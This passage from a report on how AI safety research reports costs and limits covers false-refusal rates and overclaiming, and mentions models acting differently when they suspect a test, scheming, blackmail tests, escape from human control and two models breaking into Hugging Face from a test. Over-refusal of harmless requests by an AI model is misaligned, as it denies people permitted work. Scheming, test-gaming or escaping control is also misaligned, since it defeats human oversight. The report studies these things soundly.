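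One demonstration compared two wordings of a claim, with the same evidence for both. The version that began with "We formally prove" scored 0.85 because the paper contained only experiments. The version that began with "Our observations suggest" and claimed less scored 0.1.

Only two people checked the overstatement scores, for 30 claims, and their agreement with the system was fair (0.62, where 1 is perfect). The researchers used only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score, so the collection does not represent the field. They recommend treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely at a paper, not as grounds for rejecting it.

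For safety measures, the larger weakness is that a paper has no evidence about costs its authors didn't measure. Three of the four remedies for the safety tax in Section 3's comparison were proposed without a test for false refusals. A system that checks those papers' claims only against their own results could still find every sentence well supported.

Average scores cause a related problem. Oh examined claims that a method is "state of the art", or better than all its rivals, in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026). At major AI conferences from 2021 to 2025, often more than 30% of abstracts contained the phrase, though an abstract can mention the state of the art without claiming to advance it. Oh then compared the top 20 models on each of ten benchmarks in pairs and tested three assumptions that readers might make about the model with the better average:

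- its lead is not tiny compared with the variation between tasks;
- it wins on more than 60% of the tasks;
- it stays ahead if its best fifth of the tasks are removed.

In more than half of Oh's comparisons, at least one assumption was false. For example, a method that gains 10 points on one of ten tasks and loses half a point on each of the other nine raises the average by 0.55 points, but removing the task it gained on reverses the result. Averages can hide an alignment tax in the same way. Oh tested benchmark rankings, not the sentences in abstracts, so the results do not show how many papers made unjustified claims.

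Human reviewers can catch differences in wording that an automatic check of the abstract would miss. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case about scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The abstract describes the AI as "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. The argument diagram states that the model "could not" cause severe harm, without limiting the claim to scheming. The reviewers thought Google DeepMind had made the broader claim deliberately, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm from any cause. But the evidence covered only specific models in a loosely defined internal setting.

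### From one model to "AI"

A claim can also be too broad because it covers more models than were tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) studied 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education or scientific reasoning. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts (95% interval 47.3–57.9%) drew conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% a year.

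In one invented example, researchers test GPT-4o mini on medical diagnosis, without tools or extended reasoning, and conclude that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Mitigation papers can overgeneralize in the same way, but optimistically. The LoRA paper's title refers to "Reasoning LLMs" in general, but the largest model in its tests had 14 billion parameters.

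An AI model classified the abstracts, and the researchers adjusted the total for its expected errors. They lacked the resources for human coders on this scale, so they compared the results of different AI models on 150 papers instead. They did not repeat any of the original tests, so they cannot say which general conclusions were false. A broad conclusion may well be true even if a study of one model can't support it.

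### Reviewers, readers and marketing

Researchers may fear that admitting a cost will lead reviewers to reject their paper. In their checklist for authors, which *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) reproduces, the NeurIPS organisers mention this fear and promise to instruct reviewers not to punish honesty about limitations. The organisers evidently thought the fear was common, but that doesn't show that reviewers actually reject papers for this reason.

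Qiu and colleagues found that bolder abstracts did not receive better ratings, which is somewhat reassuring. But reviewers might ignore an abstract's tone and still mark a paper down for an alignment tax in its results table. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers* (2026) notes that relatively little research connects promotion in published articles with reviewers' evaluations. The evidence that readers reward bold writing is better, so a researcher who wants citations and press coverage has some reason to write boldly even if reviewers are indifferent.

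A company's commercial interest is a reason to check its claims about its products, but it doesn't show whether those claims are too optimistic or too pessimistic. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) notes that Elon Musk called self-driving almost "a solved problem" and later had to qualify such claims repeatedly. Anthropic, however, warned that prompt injection was far from solved while it was selling access to a browser agent. A company that expects attackers to find a weakness may prefer to warn customers first.

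Critics can exaggerate too. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that focuses on the harms of AI systems that work too well and overlooks how often real systems fail at basic tasks. Announcing the collapse of a well-known safeguard also makes a good headline, but nobody seems to have measured whether alignment researchers overstate failures more or less often than successes.

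### Underclaiming

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) warned that language researchers had become so wary of hype that they often overcorrected, making the systems of the time seem much less capable than they were.

One cause was that papers cited old failures as if they were current. In 2017, researchers added distracting sentences to a reading test. The best system they studied scored 81 on the original test and 39 on the altered one. By 2019 a newer system scored 89 and 69, but a 2020 paper still cited the old result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". New research also tended to study older models. In a random sample of ten papers analysing language models at a 2021 conference, none covered a model released after summer 2019.

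Another cause was test questions that researchers had selected because some model got them wrong. That model scores zero on such a test however good it is, and similar models will also do badly. Bowman therefore considers absolute scores on these tests meaningless as measures of ability.

Bowman gives two reasons why understating AI's abilities is harmful. A company that sees its system working well will not trust researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. And society can't prepare for powerful AI if experts keep understating its progress. Bowman explained in a forum post that the paper was partly an attempt to interest language researchers in AI risk, but readers can check its examples without sharing that concern.

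Later work supports the point about old models. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on a capabilities index, somewhat more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure may exaggerate the delay, because they had to estimate the date of testing for many papers. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the gap was only 3.52 points.

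*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) defends underclaiming as a useful counterweight to hype. In 2018, for example, critics rightly objected to a claim that machine translation had matched human translators, because the experiment behind it was poorly designed. But by 2025 the claim looked much more reasonable, and people who remembered only the objection would have underestimated the technology.

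Researchers can underclaim about safety measures in the same ways. For example, they would underclaim if they quoted the 48% refusal rate from Sun and colleagues' deliberately difficult tests as the rate that the training causes in everyday use. Difficult inputs are more appropriate for testing protection, because real attackers also look for whatever works. Bowman adds that researchers often underclaim about other people's existing methods. The overly harsh verdict by He and colleagues on an existing way of training models against prompt injection fits this pattern.

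Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Bowman did not extend the rule to successes, reasoning that developers usually preserve them in the next generation of models but try to remove failures. This is reasonable for capabilities but less so for safeguards. A new model can usually still translate French, but a defence that stopped every attack last year may fail against this year's attackers, so a report of its success needs the same details.

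## Rules and norms for stating costs and what remains unsolved

Bowman's advice is voluntary, but some rules for reporting safety measures carry more weight. By late 2026, the main ones were a conference checklist, a standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests, an EU code of practice and a California law. All four cover limitations or remaining risk in some form. None requires developers to state how much capability a mitigation removed or how many harmless requests it now blocks.

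### Papers and model reports

Authors who submit a paper to NeurIPS must complete a 16-question checklist, and the organisers reject papers without it before review. Under the 2026 guidelines, authors should state important assumptions and limitations in the abstract and introduction, and match their claims to how far the results can be expected to generalise. They must also say whether they report error bars. Answering "no" to a question is generally not in itself a reason for rejection.

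One question covers the computing power used in experiments, including failed ones, which is a cost of doing the research rather than of using the result. Researchers could therefore propose a new kind of safety training, never test it for false refusals, and still answer all 16 questions honestly.

NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers whether authors were honest about both the strengths and the weaknesses of their work. It also accepts papers whose main contribution is a negative result, even if they offer no remedy, which helps researchers who break a published safeguard. But the result must be surprising, so a careful re-test that confirms what most people already suspected may not qualify.

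In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed the first common standard for companies' model reports, covering benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria include stating which safeguards were active during a test, how uncertain the scores are, how well human experts do, and what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. A developer could therefore score well with a thorough report of a poor test.

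In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. All three predate the standard. Sixteen of the criteria were met, fully or in part, by at least one report. No report met another seven, including the criterion about what would prove the conclusion wrong. In November 2026, Mowshowitz made the same complaint about Anthropic's biology results.

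A missing detail can change what a result seems to mean. OpenAI gave o3 an easier version of a virology test, with one correct answer per question, and it scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1. When the test's developers later used their harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers of the original report could have concluded that o3 was no more capable in virology than o1.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines scattered published evaluation results for language models in one format, which should make gaps easier to see. But it covers only what people can derive from the published record, so it can't fill in costs that nobody measured.

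### The EU code and California's SB 53

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to comply. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's risks and mitigations before putting the model on the market.

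Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognise the importance of continuing to assess whether their mitigations work. The chapter is the strictest of the four rules on residual risk. A company must justify accepting the remaining risk, state its safety margins, and describe conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Mitigations must withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks.

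The company must also describe each mitigation's limitations. The chapter's example is that training a model on instances of bad behaviour can make later instances harder to detect. Anthropic ran into this problem when it trained Claude on near-copies of its blackmail test. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety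 incidents, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports.

The EU's ability to enforce the AI Act is limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from within a test. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The Commission has since opened a complaints channel for the public and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

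The code's text is also open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) deals only with how to interpret one commitment, on who inside a company oversees, owns, monitors and checks its risks.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment that explains what part outside evaluators played. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

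SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Of the four rules, this comes closest to banning overclaiming, but it covers a narrow range of claims. A company might break the law by exaggerating how well its model protects against bioweapons, but not by concealing a large rise in false refusals.

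Developers can satisfy much of both sets of rules with the same documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* offers a common format for the reports that three regulatory frameworks, including the EU code, require on the safeguards and residual risks of models that companies use internally. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

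### Safety cases and the doubts that could defeat them

In a safety case, the author explains why test results are reassuring instead of listing them and leaving readers to work that out. The author starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular setting, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. The author then looks for defeaters, which are doubts that would make the argument fail if true.

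Suppose the developer of model D, from the invented four-model example at the start of this report, claims that D is acceptably safe to offer through a monitored chat service. The argument might rest on three smaller claims: D rarely complies with harmful requests, monitoring catches most of the remaining cases, and staff can withdraw the model quickly. A critic could raise these doubts about the first claim.

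| Doubt | Response | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The AI judge may have missed harmful answers | People re-mark a random sample and find few errors | A small, measured error rate |
| The test used only old jailbreaks | Testers attack D adaptively and often succeed | The developer has to weaken the claim and rely more on monitoring |
| D may behave well only when it recognises a test | No available experiment settles this | A residual doubt, which the developer has to accept openly or treat as a reason not to release |

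As the table shows, evidence can remove a doubt, the developer can change the system or narrow the claim, or the doubt can stay in the document with a reason for accepting it. The third option is the most useful to a regulator because it shows exactly which risks the developer is taking. It also tempts the developer to describe a serious doubt as minor, so the case needs a reader who is trying to refute it.

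But a safety case doesn't have to cover usefulness, so a model that refused every request would have an excellent one. British safety law addresses a similar problem by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means comparing the benefit of a further precaution with its cost. An AI developer could likewise explain its choice between B and D, but the four rules above don't require it to.

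### What happened when medicine adopted such rules

Medicine has decades of experience with treatments whose benefits get more attention than their harms. McCaslin and colleagues mention the painkiller Vioxx, whose maker obscured worrying data on heart risks before withdrawing the drug. In 1996, journal editors and researchers introduced CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. Ioannidis and colleagues added ten recommendations on side effects in *Better Reporting of Harms in Randomized Trials* (2004). These include mentioning harms in the title or abstract if the study collected data on them, explaining how researchers looked for them, and giving the rate of each harm in each group of patients.

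A rate of false refusals means little without the rate for the same model before the mitigation. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives an example. With either of two simple text filters in place, users failed to get an answer to 8% of 100 harmless prompts. The filters had blocked none of these prompts, and the unprotected model also refused 8%. Adding a prompt that primed the model to refuse raised the figure to 39% (95% interval 30–49%), although the added prompt blocked no requests directly. With that prompt, the figure was 86% on a second, larger set of harmless prompts.

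Checklists do not stop authors from putting a favourable slant on a disappointing result, which medical researchers call spin. In 2010, Boutron and colleagues examined 72 randomised trials whose main result was not statistically significant. They found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts and in 18% of the titles. In a later experiment, they gave 300 clinicians abstracts of cancer trials, either with the original spin or with it removed and the data unchanged. Clinicians who read the spun versions rated the treatment about 0.7 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect was modest, but it occurred among expert readers.

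The evidence that reporting rules change practice is mixed. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues compared trials in journals that did and did not endorse CONSORT. Reporting was more complete in the endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. Better journals may be more likely to endorse CONSORT, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference. Reporting of harms improved less. A 2013 review by Hodkinson and colleagues found it still incomplete and inconsistent nearly a decade after the ten recommendations.

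Checklists have probably disappointed in part because journals that endorse them may do little to enforce them. Rangarajan and Krishnan cite research finding that readability was more stable or improved over seventy years in journals that enforced explicit writing guidelines. They propose seven standards for NeurIPS to pilot in 2027, including a plain-language summary and a limit on new acronyms in abstracts. Clearer abstracts would help readers notice a tradeoff only if the abstracts mention it.

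### Navaie's code, applied to an invented claim

Three of the eight principles in Navaie's code bear most directly on how authors word a claim.

The strength of a claim should match the evidence. Authors therefore need clear measures of success, suitable baselines, and at least one test of whether the result holds under changed conditions. They should also list the uncertainties, state the remaining risk, and describe what evidence would show that statement to be wrong. Finally, they should explain plainly what the result does and does not imply, when others may rely on it, and what would require an update.

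Claims with higher stakes have to meet more requirements. An early idea needs only labeled conjectures, a simple register and disclosed conflicts of interest. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic failure also needs testing by attackers or an independent team. A claim used to justify releasing a model has to meet all eight principles.

Navaie's code would still let a developer leave out an alignment tax. It requires authors to report failures alongside successes and to name their main outcomes in advance, but it lets them choose those outcomes. A developer who never planned to measure false refusals would have no result to disclose. A full report on model D therefore needs to state costs as well as include Navaie's three elements.

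The original announcement was "D cuts harmful compliance by 95%". With further invented figures, a full version might read:

> On a fixed test of 1,000 harmful requests, model D complied with 2% (95% interval 1.3–3.1%), compared with 40% (37.0–43.1%) for the same model without the mitigation. The mitigation lowered the model's score on our capability benchmark from 80 to 70 and raised its refusal rate on 500 harmless requests by ordinary users from 1% (0.4–2.3%) to 6% (4.2–8.4%). We also built model B, which scored 78 and complied with 10% of the harmful requests, but we have not measured its false refusals. We chose D because the harmful requests that B answered and D refused were mostly about pathogens. An outside team then attacked D with 200 harmful requests, rewording each up to 50 times, and got harmful answers to 62 of them (31%, interval 25–38%). After 500 steps of fine-tuning on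 ordinary customer data, D's compliance on the fixed test rose from 2% to 21%, so we do not let customers fine-tune it. These results support offering D through our monitored chat service, but not releasing its weights or giving it access to email and payments. A persistent attacker will often succeed, and we rely on monitoring to limit the harm.

The register could be a short table that the developer keeps up to date after release.

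| Assumption or gap | What would show a problem |
|---|---|
| D behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test | More harmful answers in real conversations than in the test |
| One benchmark represents D's general ability | A large loss on a skill that the benchmark doesn't cover |
| 50 attempts are about as many as a real attacker would make | Automated attacks with thousands of attempts in our logs |

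Many people will read only a headline or an abstract, and the main facts fit there too: "D cut compliance with harmful requests from 40% to 2% on a fixed test, but lost 10 benchmark points, refused six times as many harmless requests, and complied with 31% of requests under adaptive attack." This version is much less exciting than the original, but it includes what a customer, a regulator and a rival researcher each most need to know.

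Nobody has yet tested whether papers that follow the code are more reliable, and Navaie says the code should be considered a proposal until someone does.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Published details can help attackers. If a report lists which disguises get past a classifier, attackers can use them. McCaslin and colleagues advise developers to leave hazardous details out of what they publish, show them to an independent body, and publish its statement. Navaie suggests options between full publication and secrecy, such as removing the dangerous parts, sharing them only with vetted researchers, or releasing them later. A named committee would decide, record its reasons, and set a date to review the decision.

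These arrangements cover the difficult cases, but most of the figures missing from the papers and announcements in this report would not have been dangerous to publish. An attacker learns almost nothing from a lower mathematics score or a higher rate of false refusals. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) identifies one exception. It reports a fix for a gap in how AI guards cover images, and how often the fix leads to harmless requests being refused. It notes that attackers could exploit this by making a guarded system refuse ordinary users. The paper publishes the tradeoff despite this risk, which also gives developers a reason to care about false refusals.

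Companies also have trade secrets. Navaie responds that drug companies keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. AI companies could similarly publish their evidence without their training methods. But a good description of an AI test sometimes reveals what the company trained on, which weakens the comparison. In such cases, evaluators embedded in the company can check the details and publish their conclusions.

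The disadvantage of reporting costs first is harder to remove. A company that reports its costs in full may look worse than a rival with equally large but unpublished costs, and it also pays for the extra testing. Navaie treats this as a coordination failure and suggests three ways to change the incentives. Conferences could require the evidence for acceptance, funders could reserve 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims, and regulators could write similar requirements into their codes. SB 53 already sets the same minimum requirements for every large developer it covers, but they don't include reporting costs.

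Even when a rule applies to everyone, authors can learn which phrases satisfy a checklist and fill their limitations sections with harmless ones. Navaie proposes random checks of published data and code, a lottery that selects important claims for independent testing, and a public place to report errors. Navaie admits that a well-funded organisation could still produce convincing but empty paperwork. The lottery is the most promising of these ideas because authors can't prepare for an honest replication by choosing better words. Small research groups would need help with the cost, or the rules would favour large companies.

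The last objection is that candour could discourage useful mitigations. A manager who reads that D loses 10 benchmark points may decide to release the unprotected model A instead. This is a danger if the report emphasises the drawbacks more than the benefits, or leaves out options with smaller drawbacks, such as B. But hiding the drawbacks only delays their discovery, since customers soon notice when a model refuses ordinary requests.

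Publishing a safety measure's drawbacks can help to reduce them, since outside researchers can hardly fix a problem they don't know about. After Anthropic published how much extra computation its classifiers required, its researchers focused their next paper on reducing it. Lin and colleagues took up the losses in reading and translation performance that OpenAI had published. Neither case proves that disclosure caused the improvement, because both companies had commercial reasons to want safeguards with fewer drawbacks.

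### Can alignment be solved?

Most of the rules above concern a single mitigation. People disagree more over what "solved" means for alignment as a whole, because some plans depend on whether alignment is solved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, wants AI development to stop until someone has solved the alignment problem.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment may never be solved, first because it has no fixed target. People disagree about values, values change, and AI systems themselves may change them. If widespread use of AI makes people more willing to let it act independently, the systems will have changed the standard they are judged by.

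The second reason comes from computer science. Großmann cites a proof that no procedure can decide, for every sufficiently general program, whether it satisfies a given alignment property on all possible inputs. For simpler neural networks the question is decidable but NP-hard, so no known method can answer it quickly in every case. Nor can a finite number of tests answer it when the possible inputs are unlimited.

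Third, aligned parts can form a misaligned whole. In one study Großmann describes, organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. All the models had received the same kind of safety training. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies of this kind showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

The mathematical results are sound, but they rule out less than the title suggests. Similar results apply to ordinary software, and engineers still prove useful facts about particular programs, often by writing the programs in a restricted way that makes proof easier. Großmann accepts this and writes that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions, but argues that nobody can give a general guarantee for open-ended use. "Alignment Cannot Be Guaranteed in General" would have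 been a more accurate title.

Großmann argues that rare failures add up, in response to the view that society doesn't need a guarantee and can accept a very low failure rate, as it does with aircraft. If one conversation in ten million goes badly wrong and a service handles a billion a day, about 100 will go badly wrong every day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the failures are. A hundred rude answers hardly matter, but a single successful attempt by a model to escape human control could matter more than all the other failures together.

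Two researchers at Anthropic differ in how optimistic they are about alignment, but neither claims it is solved. In the November 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger thinks current models are mostly well aligned, but that the hardest part will come when people have to oversee systems whose work they can no longer check. In *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable*, published in January 2026, Jan Leike points to models' improving results in alignment tests and expects AI systems to take over much of the remaining research.

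Later events give some support to both Leike and Hubinger. Chen and colleagues' AI agents succeeded, as Leike would hope, but they worked on failures that a program could score, and Hubinger worries mainly about failures that nobody knows how to score. The Mythos 5 incident in July and newer models' frequent suspicion that they are being tested also support Hubinger's caution.

Großmann and Leike disagree less than their titles imply, because they use different standards for solving alignment. Großmann's standard is a guarantee that covers every situation and keeps holding as society changes. Leike's is closer to a model that people can trust with the next stage of research. Alignment could therefore be solvable by Leike's standard but not by Großmann's. Anyone who plans to restart AI development once alignment is "solved" would have to choose a standard in advance, since under Großmann's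 the pause would never end.
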